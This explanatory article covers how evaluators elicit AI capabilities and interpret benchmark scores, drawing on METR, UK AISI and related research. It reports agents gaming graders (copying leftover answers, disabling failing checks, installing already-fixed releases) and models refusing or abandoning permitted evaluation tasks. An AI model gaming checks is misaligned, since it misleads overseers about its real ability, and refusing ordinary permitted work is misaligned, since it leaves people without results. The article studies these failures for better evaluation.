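# Eliciting AI capabilities in evaluations and comparing reported benchmark scores

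## What a benchmark score measures and what elicitation is

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the system has completed each one. The score is usually the share of tasks completed. Developers publish scores when they release a model, government institutes use them to judge whether a model could help someone break into a computer network, and companies consult them before buying. The score depends on the model, the instructions it received, the software that let it act, the computing power it could use and the method of grading, although readers tend to attribute it to the model alone. Evaluators choose all of these except the model, and different choices would give a different score. Elicitation is the part of their work meant to bring out what the model can do.

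### One task, from instruction to score

A hypothetical benchmark contains 100 small software projects, each with a bug. In one project, a billing program rounds each line of an invoice before adding the lines, so some totals are off by a cent. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, has two sentences: "Find out why some totals are wrong and fix the program. Do not change the tests."

A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot open a file. The software around the model, called the scaffold, runs the commands the model writes, adds the output to the conversation and prompts the model for the next step. The scaffold also shortens the conversation when it grows too long for the model to read at once, and ends the run, normally when the model signals that the work is finished. A model working inside a scaffold is called an agent.

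The harness is the software that runs the whole benchmark. It makes a fresh copy of the billing project, passes the prompt to the model and enforces limits, chiefly the token budget. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and this harness ends the run once the model has used 500,000 of them. The grader, a set of twelve tests hidden from the model, then feeds invoices to the repaired program and compares its totals with the correct ones. A task scores 1 if all twelve tests match and 0 otherwise. After 100 tasks, the harness counts 62 scores of 1, and the evaluator reports 62%.

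The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, makes an open-source framework called *Inspect*. It splits an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The solver can be a single call to the model or an entire agent scaffold, and elicitation mostly changes the solver.

Suppose someone reads the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did in each run. The model ran out of tokens while still working in nine of the 38 failures. In another five, the scaffold had trimmed a long error message and cut the line the model needed. The other 24 ended in a wrong repair. In four of the 62 passes, the model had found the expected answers in a leftover file and written a program that returns them. The pass rate, the share of tasks passed by any means, is therefore 62%, while the solve rate, which excludes cheating, is 58%. If the 24 wrong repairs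 reflect real limits, the model could honestly solve between 58% and 76% of the tasks, because it may or may not be able to solve the 14 where it ran out of tokens or lost part of an error message and the four where it cheated.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, follows the same steps on a larger scale. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff first choose a scaffold for a new model by testing it on a small development set, whose tasks are used only to improve the setup. They then run each task in a separate test set six times, check whether the model had enough tokens, and search the transcripts for cheating. The process involves about 1,000 runs and takes at least a week or two.

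### Scores in hours

METR reports the result as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. The researchers assembled 170 tasks and timed professionals on most of them. One task, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Another, writing a script that converts data from one format to another with only examples to infer the rules from, takes 56 minutes. AI agents attempted the same tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve of success against human time for each agent. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, it was about 50 minutes.

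The humans are people who would plausibly do such work for a living. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein explained that timing random passers-by would not give a useful estimate, and that METR averages only the times from successful attempts.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The agent's success rate on tasks of that length averages about 50%, but it varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length METR saw it succeed every time on a third of them, fail every time on another third, and have mixed results on the rest.

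METR (2026) regards time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. In January it enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those. A few runs on long tasks can therefore shift a strong model's figure a great deal.

### How far elicitation goes, and how much it adds

Elicitation is anything evaluators do after training to bring out what a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line or the internet, scaffolds, picking the best of several answers, and setups in which copies of a model criticise one another. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples, also counts as elicitation.

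Sources disagree about how far elicitation should go. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a search for an upper bound on what the model might achieve in use. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, calls only for the level of performance that the evaluator's question requires. This broader definition is more useful because many evaluators are not interested in the upper bound. But it leaves "under-elicitation" somewhat imprecise. The term means a score below what the model could reach with reasonable further elicitation, and what counts as reasonable depends on why the evaluator wants the score.

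In 2025, AISI was still citing an estimate that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the computing used to create a model. The estimate comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which measures a technique's benefit as a "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it would need an estimated compute C′ to match that score, the gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

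Davidson and colleagues found that most techniques improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by more than 5 would, and some as much as multiplying it by more than 20. "Five to twenty" is therefore a loose summary, since some gains were above 20. For teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions, the estimate was above 3,900 on instruction following, but there was no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, had low confidence in the individual estimates, and warned that a gain in one domain often does not carry over to others.

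An experiment from the same period suggests that most of the gains came from post-training. METR (2024) tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. The model succeeded on 5% before any training to follow instructions, and OpenAI's post-training had raised that to 30% by the June 2023 version. METR reached 38% by adding better tools and prompts, plus a second model that chose among eight candidate actions at every step, but this last increase could have been due to chance. METR still expected substantial room for improvement. However, any released model has already been through post-training, so an evaluator who applied the 2023 multiples to a current model as a correction would count much of the gain twice.

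### Can and tends to

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do; *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws the line in nearly those words. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give it a mathematical form. For capability they borrow a formula from educational testing, in which the chance of success on a task is

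1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, and a sets how steeply the chance rises. More ability never hurts, and when ability equals difficulty the chance is one half.

Unlike capabilities, propensities can do as much damage when they are too high as when they are too low. In one example from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these options pay $10, $15 and $5. A model that is too risk-averse takes the certain $10, and one that is too risk-seeking takes the 1% chance of $500, though both may be able to calculate that the second option pays most on average. For propensities, the researchers therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is likely when the propensity is in a middle range. In their experiments, capability and propensity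 together predicted performance better than either did alone.

No capability test entirely removes the effect of a model's propensities. A model asked to repair the billing program might refuse, wait for an approval that will never come, or submit its repair unchecked with most of its tokens unspent. METR (2024) classes such failures as spurious in its elicitation guidelines, because a small change to the training or the scaffold would remove them, and contrasts them with real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. METR called these categories informed guesses, and Redwood Research concedes that it has no precise way to separate skills from propensities, so the practical test is whether the failure can be removed with little effort.

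### Too low and too high

Cheating is also a propensity, and it distorts the score in the other direction. A model cheats when it reaches a passing score in a way that the task forbids or that its designers did not intend to allow. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman sort the cases they found into two kinds. In "solution contamination" the model obtains the answer, for instance by installing a newer release of the software in which the fault is already fixed. In "grader gaming" it satisfies the grader without doing the work, for instance by disabling the checks that its code would fail. Their definition counts only attempts that achieve a passing score. AISI's definition, as CyberScoop quotes it, covers any forbidden or out-of-scope action in pursuit of a shortcut, so it also counts failed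 attempts. Cheating rates under the two definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

A benchmark score understates a model's capability when there is too little elicitation, and overstates it when elicitation pushes the model into cheating. Suppose the evaluator of the 100 projects adds a line to the prompt saying that the tests must pass, whatever it takes, and the score rises from 62% to 70%. The model may now be checking its repairs more carefully, or it may be searching for leftover answer files, and the total score doesn't show which. METR (2026) believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often models cheat. The way cheating is scored can greatly change a result. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when cheating runs were marked as failures, and at more than 270 hours when the same runs were marked as successes.

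Evaluators can also inflate a score by tuning their prompts on the same tasks that produce the final result. NAAIMES warns that this fits the setup to those tasks.

A single score can contain both errors. The original 62% was too low because of the fourteen spoiled runs and too high because of the four cheated ones, and the two errors may not cancel out. Counting a cheated run as a failure is only a convention, because a model that copied the answer might also have been able to work it out.

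### What the score is for

How much elicitation is enough depends on the decision that the score will inform. If the score is meant to set an upper bound on what a determined user could get out of a model, the evaluator has to work at least as hard as that user would. METR's reasons are that people may fine-tune a stolen or openly published model, and that the many users of a widely available one will try approaches that no evaluator thought of. In a 2026 evaluation, AISI gave models access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to match what a capable attacker could do. Redwood Research describes the evaluators as a stand-in for the attacker, so the bound holds if they are more capable than the attacker. That is probably true of a hundred full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. But the whole research community can work on an openly published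 model, and no evaluation team is more capable than that community, so the bound weakens as outsiders find better methods.

AISI notes that its test conditions do not reflect how the general public receives these models, so a score from that setup would mislead a company that wants to know what its staff will get from a model. For this purpose, NAAIMES advises evaluators to copy the prompts, style of interaction and difficulty of real use. Some elicitation is still necessary, because a scaffold that truncates error messages also misrepresents ordinary use, but it should not go beyond what ordinary users have. Even then, automatic tests may overstate the model's performance. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when their work is judged holistically instead of by an automatic test.

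When ranking models, treating them evenly matters more than how much effort goes into elicitation. Evaluators can use a fixed protocol, which gives every model the same setup, or best-effort elicitation, which gives each model the setup that suits it best. NAAIMES recommends grading every model the same way but choosing the rest of the setup to fit the evaluator's purpose, since a prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about what that model could do.

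Suppose the model from the billing example solves 45% of the 100 projects for ordinary users, 58% in the standard setup, and 74% after a month of work on prompts and tools with a much larger token budget. A rival solves 52%, 63% and 70% under the same three conditions. A security agency worried about the first model needs the 74% figure, because 58% would badly underestimate what the model can do. An employer should plan around 45%. The rival scores higher with ordinary users and in the standard setup, but lower after the month of work.

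## Choosing prompts, tools and scaffolds

After choosing a model and a benchmark, an evaluator still has to choose the prompt wording, tools and scaffold. No theory predicts which combination will work best, so evaluators experiment, usually in this order. They start with a simple setup as a baseline, pilot it on a few tasks, read the transcripts, sort the failures by cause and fix what they can on a development set. Then they freeze the setup, run it on a separate test set and report that score.

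AISI published a protocol along these lines in July 2025 because elicitation methods were often inconsistent and carried over poorly between models and tasks. Its researchers establish a baseline, decide what type of analysis to do and run a pilot study. They guard against test material leaking into the tuning, fix egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might raise its score. They report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms.

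### Dividing the tasks and setting a baseline

NAAIMES, citing AISI's protocol, recommends dividing the tasks into three groups with no overlap. Two to five tasks are for experimenting by hand, 70–80% are for tuning the setup, and 20–30% are for the final score. The evaluator does not look at the final group until the tuning is over. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and on a small benchmark they leave too few tasks for a precise final score. A benchmark of 100 software projects, for example, would have about 25 for the test. If a model has a 50% chance on each of them, the standard error of its score is 10 points, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The evaluator would do better to tune on 30 or 40 projects and keep the rest for the test.

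NAAIMES wrote this advice mainly for automatic tests of models that answer questions, but it expects many of the practices to suit agents too. The network will pay particular attention to agents in its next round of guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The usual baseline for agents is a ReAct ("reasoning and acting") scaffold, a simple loop in which the model reasons before each tool call and submits its answer with a special tool. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the documentation for Inspect's version, recommends comparing any more complex agent with this one, and warns that hand-tuned agents can have surprising difficulty beating it on a diverse set of tasks. Inspect's default prompt has six sentences. It opens with "You are a helpful assistant attempting to submit the best possible answer", and a later sentence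 begins "Do some reasoning before your actions". The rest explains how the tools work and how to submit.

METR's 2024 guidelines set minimum requirements for a model's tools. The model needs room to reason step by step, a command line whose output it can see, and a way to handle tasks that outgrow its context window, the amount of text it can read at once. By default, Inspect ends a run when the context window is full. To let the run continue, the evaluator can switch on truncation, which removes roughly 30% of the conversation, or compaction, which can replace older messages with a summary. An evaluator who overlooks this setting will record some long tasks as failures of the model.

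### The pilot and the transcripts

A pilot is a small run that tests whether the setup works before the evaluator pays for a large one. NAAIMES advises alternating small debugging runs with larger ones until the results settle, and labelling every log with its purpose and settings. It also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores. A large discrepancy can be the only sign that the company hosting the model is running it with a shorter context window or at lower numerical precision.

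The evaluator then reads the transcripts, especially those of failed runs. UK AISI's October 2025 analysis of 6,390 transcripts is the most detailed account of what such reading reveals. Nine models from two unnamed developers made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks, in which the agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. The models used a ReAct scaffold with five tools and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Researchers read a sample of failures from ten tasks, then counted messages and tool calls, searched for key phrases, and had another language model label messages in a subset of the runs.

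About 30% of one model's transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually typed into the tool for submitting flags. It called that tool 60,000 times over 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused, so the model's success rate was close to useless as a measure of capability.

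Three other models started work but later gave up. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help, or summarised their progress and stopped using tools. One wrote a long farewell. AISI had also set reasoning effort to "high" for the four models with a reasoning mode, but two of them hardly used it.

Having a language model check 90 transcripts for one kind of statement cost only about £30, and checking message by message was more reliable than checking whole transcripts. But AISI only spot-checked the labels. It also did not fix the faults and rerun the tasks, so the study does not show how many more tasks the models would have solved.

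### Sorting the failures

METR's guidelines add tradeoffs to the spurious and real failures described earlier, and treat each type differently.

| Type | Examples | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks | The model refuses, or leaves part of the work for a human; a bug cuts off the task instructions; the run crashes | Fix or patch all of them | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count the run as a success |
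| Real: no obvious fix | The model loses track of earlier information, lacks specialist knowledge, or forgets the goal | Try in good faith to remove them by training or better scaffolding | Leave as failures |
| Tradeoff: a fix for one task may do harm on others | The model checks every step and runs out of tokens; its summaries leave out something important; the browser tool misreads some websites | Fix at least the most important, or decide to patch them | Leave as failures, unless the evaluator chose to patch them |

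Patching a failure means correcting it by hand in one run, for example by restoring a missing file, and then letting the model continue.

METR suggests some signs that a model's failure is spurious: an attentive person with no special expertise could notice and correct it, and it recurs in the same direction. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a spurious failure, while one that errs in both directions probably has a real one. METR always counts bugs as spurious failures.

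Bugs and tradeoffs are harder to tell apart. Trimming the error messages in the example of the 100 software projects is a tradeoff by METR's definitions, although it looks like a bug. A scaffold that never trims anything runs out of room in the context window on other tasks.

The evaluator fixes the most important causes of failure, runs the development set again, and repeats. METR's stopping rule requires a fix or a patch for every spurious failure. The evaluator must also have addressed all the major types of failure, or the top five if new types still emerge after those are fixed. The limit of five keeps the process from continuing indefinitely, but it leaves some removable failures in the score. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could finish within a month. It also acknowledged that misclassifying failures distorts the score, since leaving a fixable failure in place lowers it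 and treating a real one as spurious raises it.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three types behave differently. AISI's transcripts have since supported part of the scheme. The cases where models refused or gave up were frequent, similar to one another and recognizable without expertise, as METR expected of spurious failures. AISI's study did not test METR's more important assumption, that a small fix turns such runs into fair attempts.

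The common failures have also changed. The newest model from each developer in AISI's study almost never gave up, but 31% of one model's transcripts contained a warning that the developer's usage policy had been violated. Evaluators of newer models may therefore need to put less effort into keeping them from giving up and more into getting the filters lifted. METR itself now does less elicitation than its guidelines recommend. METR (2026) describes its two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, as general and not optimised for any family of models.

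### Prompting techniques

Most repairs on the development set change the prompt or the messages the scaffold sends during a run. A few techniques account for most of these repairs.

**Step-by-step reasoning** means having the model write out its working before it answers. A model produces each token from the text so far, so every later step can use the intermediate results it has written down. Evaluators prompt for this by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" or by placing worked examples before the question.

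**Breaking the task down** means having the model divide a long job into parts and track them. UK AISI's *Deep Agent* documents a longer Inspect scaffold with a to-do list, a memory file that is kept when the scaffold shortens the conversation, and helper agents that each do one part of the job and return only a summary. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, also prompt the model to keep to-do lists on long tasks. The technique is most likely to matter when a job is too long for the context window, because the model would otherwise lose the plan.

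**Asking for several strategies before committing** helps keep a model from sticking with its first idea. For the invoice program with the rounding bug, the evaluator might ask the model for three possible causes and a quick test of each before it changes any code. However, each extra strategy uses tokens, and one model in AISI's study already wavered between approaches without such a prompt. METR also describes a tradeoff between giving up on an approach too easily and pursuing a hopeless one for too long, so the instruction is worth testing on the development set before adopting it. Broader instructions to try everything can also lead a model to cheat.

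**Self-checking** can help when a model submits its first answer with most of its tokens unused. The evaluator can ask the model to run its own tests before submitting, or add a second agent to review the work. Inspect can also grade a submission and let the model try again if it was wrong, but this amounts to allowing extra attempts, because the grader detects the error.

**Telling the model its remaining token budget** helps it decide whether to check its work again or finish. Without this information, a model that reasons carefully may run out of tokens halfway, and a hasty one may skip a second check even though it has enough tokens left. METR added messages about token use when it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

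**Keeping models from giving up early** takes more than a prompt instruction. AISI's 144-word prompt in the transcript study told the models to be tenacious and to work without user input, but three of them still gave up. Scaffolds therefore send a message whenever the model stops using its tools. Inspect's default begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". In AISI's runs, models that needed many of these messages used up tokens and context window space on them, which may have made their work worse.

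### What still helps strong models

Researchers developed most of these techniques on models that did not reason unless asked. Current models usually do, which changes what the techniques add.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave 36 models the same questions under three conditions. In the first, they asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the second, they asked for only the final answer, but many models wrote out their working anyway. In the third, they wrote the opening of the answer and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason. The most accurate model was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, step-by-step prompting raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over the third condition but by only 2.7 over the second, because it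 had answered 79% of the questions at length when asked for the answer alone.

Written reasoning thus raises this model's score by about 16 points, while the instruction to reason raises it by less than 3. The smaller figure is the relevant one for an evaluator choosing a prompt. The instruction probably adds even less for the current flagship models of three leading developers, which reason by default and no longer let users turn reasoning off.

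Including worked examples in a prompt can lower a model's score. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three small models from 2024 on grade-school mathematics. Mathstral, which its developer had tuned for mathematical reasoning, scored 83.8% when given only the question, and at most 74.2% when worked examples from the benchmark came before the question. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question alone raised its score to 86.1%. The same line raised the score of Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, from 67.3% to 81.4%. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract a model that already reasons well, because it has to imitate their style and format.

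Part of the drop in scores in that experiment came from how the grader extracted answers, not from the model's reasoning. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when the grader searched for the answer in the benchmark's own format, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its answer as a number. Reading a few of the transcripts would have revealed the problem in minutes.

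Long lists of rules that help one model may also hurt a newer one. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, wrote a prompt that told the model to use only the numbers in the problem, ignore common sense and show all its arithmetic. One problem specified 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't show up. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o reduced the number twice, once for the absentees and once for the 0.75. The strict rules prevented this error, and they raised GPT-4o's score on 100 problems from 93% to 97%. On 1,317 problems, the same rules lowered GPT-5's score from 96.36% to 94.00%, apparently because it read the questions too literally.

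The GPT-4o result is based on four problems. The GPT-5 difference is too large to attribute to chance, but it is unclear which model this was. Khan identifies it by a label dated October 2024, well before GPT-5's release.

Prompts that sound like an exam seem to change the style of an answer more than its quality. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared such prompts with plainer, workplace-style ones on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. Asking the model to show its work lengthened its reasoning by hundreds of characters or more, but accuracy improved only a little or inconsistently. In a code-repair task, the exam-style prompt improved the formatting of the answers but not the repairs. Praising caution in the prompt did help modestly when reasoning effort was high.

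AISI reports no difference in performance between its plain ReAct scaffold, the longer scaffold with planning and helper agents, and Claude Code on Cybench and Terminal-Bench 2.0, two difficult but fairly short benchmarks. It expects the longer scaffold to help only on tasks that need extended work, and advises comparing it with ReAct even on those.

Several of these experiments used small or old models on school mathematics, and none tested prompt wording on a current frontier model over a task lasting hours, where evidence matters most. Still, the results support starting with a short prompt that states the goal, the tools and the limits. The evaluator can then add one technique at a time and keep only those that raise the score on the development set. A prompt that worked on last year's model should go through the same test, since it may lower a newer model's score.

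### Why the best setup looks better than it is

Trying many setups creates a statistical problem even when every run is honest. Suppose an evaluator tries five setups on the same 100 tasks, and they are in fact equally good, each with a 50% chance of success on every task. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points.

The five scores might be 47%, 52%, 49%, 56% and 51%. The evaluator picks the fourth setup and reports 56%. On average, the highest of five draws from a normal distribution lies 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which is 5.8 points when the standard deviation is 5 points. The highest-scoring setup will therefore tend to score about 56% although its true rate is 50%. This is selection bias, because the evaluator picked the setup partly for its luck and the reported score includes that luck.

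The bias grows with the number of setups tried, from about 3 points for the better of two to 9 for the best of twenty. Someone who adjusts a prompt daily for a month will exceed twenty without noticing.

Using a separate development set to choose the setup removes the bias from the reported score. The evaluator compares the five setups on 100 development tasks, picks the one that scored 56%, and runs it once on 100 new tasks. Its luck on the development tasks doesn't carry over, so its expected score is 50%. The standard error is still 5 points, so the result could still be 45% or 55%, but it is now as likely to be too low as too high. The evaluator should report this result as the model's score, not the 56% used to choose the setup.

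In practice the bias is often smaller than in this example, because many tasks are so easy or so hard that luck hardly affects the result. If a third of the tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest have a 50% chance of success, the best of five equally good setups will score about 3 points too high. Tuning can also inflate scores in a way this arithmetic leaves out, because a prompt that the evaluator has rewritten to deal with particular tasks may contain hints that help only on those tasks. Testing on new tasks also reveals this problem.

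The protection ends if the evaluator reuses the test set to choose a setup. If the 50% is disappointing and the evaluator tries another scaffold on the same test tasks, those tasks become development tasks and the bias returns.

### Freezing the setup and running the test

Before the final run, the evaluator fixes the model version, prompts, tools, limits and grading. NAAIMES also asks for a record of every setup the evaluator tried and discarded, with the reasons, which gives outsiders some idea of how much selection went into the final choice.

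METR's guidelines make one exception to a strict freeze by allowing repairs to spurious failures during the test itself. The method of repair can change the score considerably. Suppose a model passes 25 of 50 test tasks, refuses 10 and genuinely fails the other 15. Its unrepaired score is 50%. Counting the refusals as successes gives 70%, but this assumes the model would have solved every task it refused. If the refused tasks are about as hard as the others, rerunning them with the refusals removed would give around 62%.

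Rerunning a refused task is usually better than counting the refusal as a success. Counting refusals as successes makes sense when an evaluator wants an upper bound and cannot get past the refusals. For ranking models, it is safer to decide before the test which faults justify a rerun and to apply the same list to every model.

METR lists warning signs to look for in the results:

- The model does much better on one task than on others of similar difficulty, so the difficulty estimate may be wrong.
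- Repeated runs of one task vary wildly, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The instructions may be ambiguous, the agent may sometimes crash, or a lucky guess may earn a high score.
- The success rate does not fall from near 100% on the easiest tasks to near zero on the hardest. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones suggest guessing.
- The score is much higher on the development set than on the test set, which suggests that the evaluator has fitted the setup to the development tasks. Running a less heavily tuned agent on the test set shows whether the tuning is doing harm.
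- The total falls after the evaluator excludes or reruns faulty runs. METR treats a significant fall as evidence of gaming, since repairs of this kind should not lower a score.

The last of these reflects METR's worry about developers who want their models to look less dangerous. An evaluator who wants a model to look good has the opposite incentive, and in that case the warning sign is a large rise. METR also advises running a familiar reference model through the whole procedure to check that it scores as expected.

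The evaluator then writes a report that explains why each imperfect test run fell short and addresses any warning signs. A third party can check the report against the transcripts. Each remaining failure should be real, be a tradeoff, or belong to a type that either did not appear on the development set or persisted after the work on the top five.

The report ends with the evaluators declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and do not expect another team to do significantly better on the test set. They also declare that any safety margin they have added is large enough to cover what the model could do with more elicitation. METR recommends testing the declaration by having another team try to raise the score.

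## Setting the token budget and the number of attempts

An evaluator also has to decide how many tokens a model may use per attempt and how many attempts it gets at each task. In the example of the 100 software projects, nine runs failed because the model used up its 500,000 tokens. A larger budget might have let it finish some of those repairs, and more attempts might have produced a correct repair for some of the 24 projects where it submitted a wrong one.

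An evaluator with a budget of 10 million tokens per task can let the model use them all in one long attempt or divide them among ten attempts of a million each. AISI calls these serial and parallel uses of compute. A long attempt gives the model room to explore, test its work and fix mistakes, while separate attempts let it start afresh. Hariri, Chen and colleagues note in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) that a model on a single path can recover from an early misconception only by revising its own work.

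### Estimating the chance of at least one success

With several attempts per task, evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's first Codex model. The evaluator makes n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, counts the c successes, and calculates

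pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts, then

pass@1 = 1 − C(8, 1) / C(10, 1) = 1 − 8/10 = 20%

pass@5 = 1 − C(8, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 56/252 ≈ 78%

Chen and colleagues show that a simpler calculation, which treats the observed 20% as the true chance of success and gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, is biased. If the model's true chance were 20%, its true pass@5 would be 67%, but the number of successes would vary from one batch of ten attempts to the next. Over many batches, the estimator would average 67% and the simpler calculation only about 59%.

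The evaluator should calculate pass@k for each task and then average over the tasks. Calculating it from the average success rate can badly overstate the result. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), the small model Llama-3-8B solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. With ten attempts per problem, it solves 61% of them, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Calculating from the average would give 96%, because that treats every problem as equally hard.

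A model that outperforms another when each gets one attempt may do worse when each gets many. For this reason, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, recommends reporting pass@k for values of k from 1 to 256. The best settings also depend on k. Chen and colleagues found that a low temperature, which makes the output less random, was best for a single attempt with one of their models, while a high temperature was best for 100 attempts because varied attempts are more likely to include a success.

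### Choosing one answer from many

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. In best-of-n, a selector picks one of n attempts and only that one counts. The selector might be a set of tests, a majority vote or another language model. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of programming problems with a single attempt. Given 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of them. When the researchers submitted only the attempt the model gave the highest average probability per token, the score was 44.5%.

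*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how quickly selector errors reduce the benefit of extra attempts. A small model solved 21% of school mathematics problems on one attempt and had a pass@32 of 77%, which best-of-32 matched with a perfect selector. When the researchers reversed 10% of the selector's verdicts, the best-of-32 score fell to 53%, and when they reversed 30%, it fell to 29%. A majority vote scored 46%.

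Making more attempts does not solve this problem. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct, and the selector accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts an average of 18 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. If it submits one of these at random, its success rate cannot exceed 18/26, or 69%, even as pass@k approaches 100%. Iyengar derives this limit and finds a similar gap in real data. The accuracy of majority voting over Llama-3-8B's answers to MATH stayed near 43%, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer reached 98%.

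Mistakes in the scoring code can also obscure the difference. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) used a language model to select the best answer, but its code replaced the model's choice with a majority vote. This inflated the best-of-n scores by 8 to 17 points, and nothing in the results looked wrong.

Pass@k is the right measure when users can easily recognise a success and failures do them little harm. For instance, a hacker knows when an exploit has opened a server, and a mathematician can run a proof checker. But a failed attack may alert the defenders, so a high k can overstate the threat. Best-of-n represents a product that generates several answers and shows the user one, and pass@1 represents a user who runs the agent once and accepts the result. Some users need every run to succeed, which is much harder. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites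 a customer-service benchmark where performance can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when all eight runs must succeed.

### AISI's capability curves

A capability curve plots a model's score against the compute it is allowed to use. Noam Brown of OpenAI argued for such curves in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, because a score at a single budget doesn't show what a model can do with more compute.

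AISI published its first large study of these curves in March 2026 with Irregular, an AI security company. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. At that rate of about 5 points per doubling, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens.

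McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the work to seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on the five non-cyber benchmarks, and took the cyber results from earlier AISI runs with an overlapping set of models.

| Benchmark | Tasks used | Typical published budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Average gain beyond the typical budget |
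|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 86 command-line tasks | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software engineering tasks | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 12 expert-level mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
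| HealthBench | 100 difficult medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| AISI capture-the-flag | 71 hacking tasks | not given | 50 million | not given |
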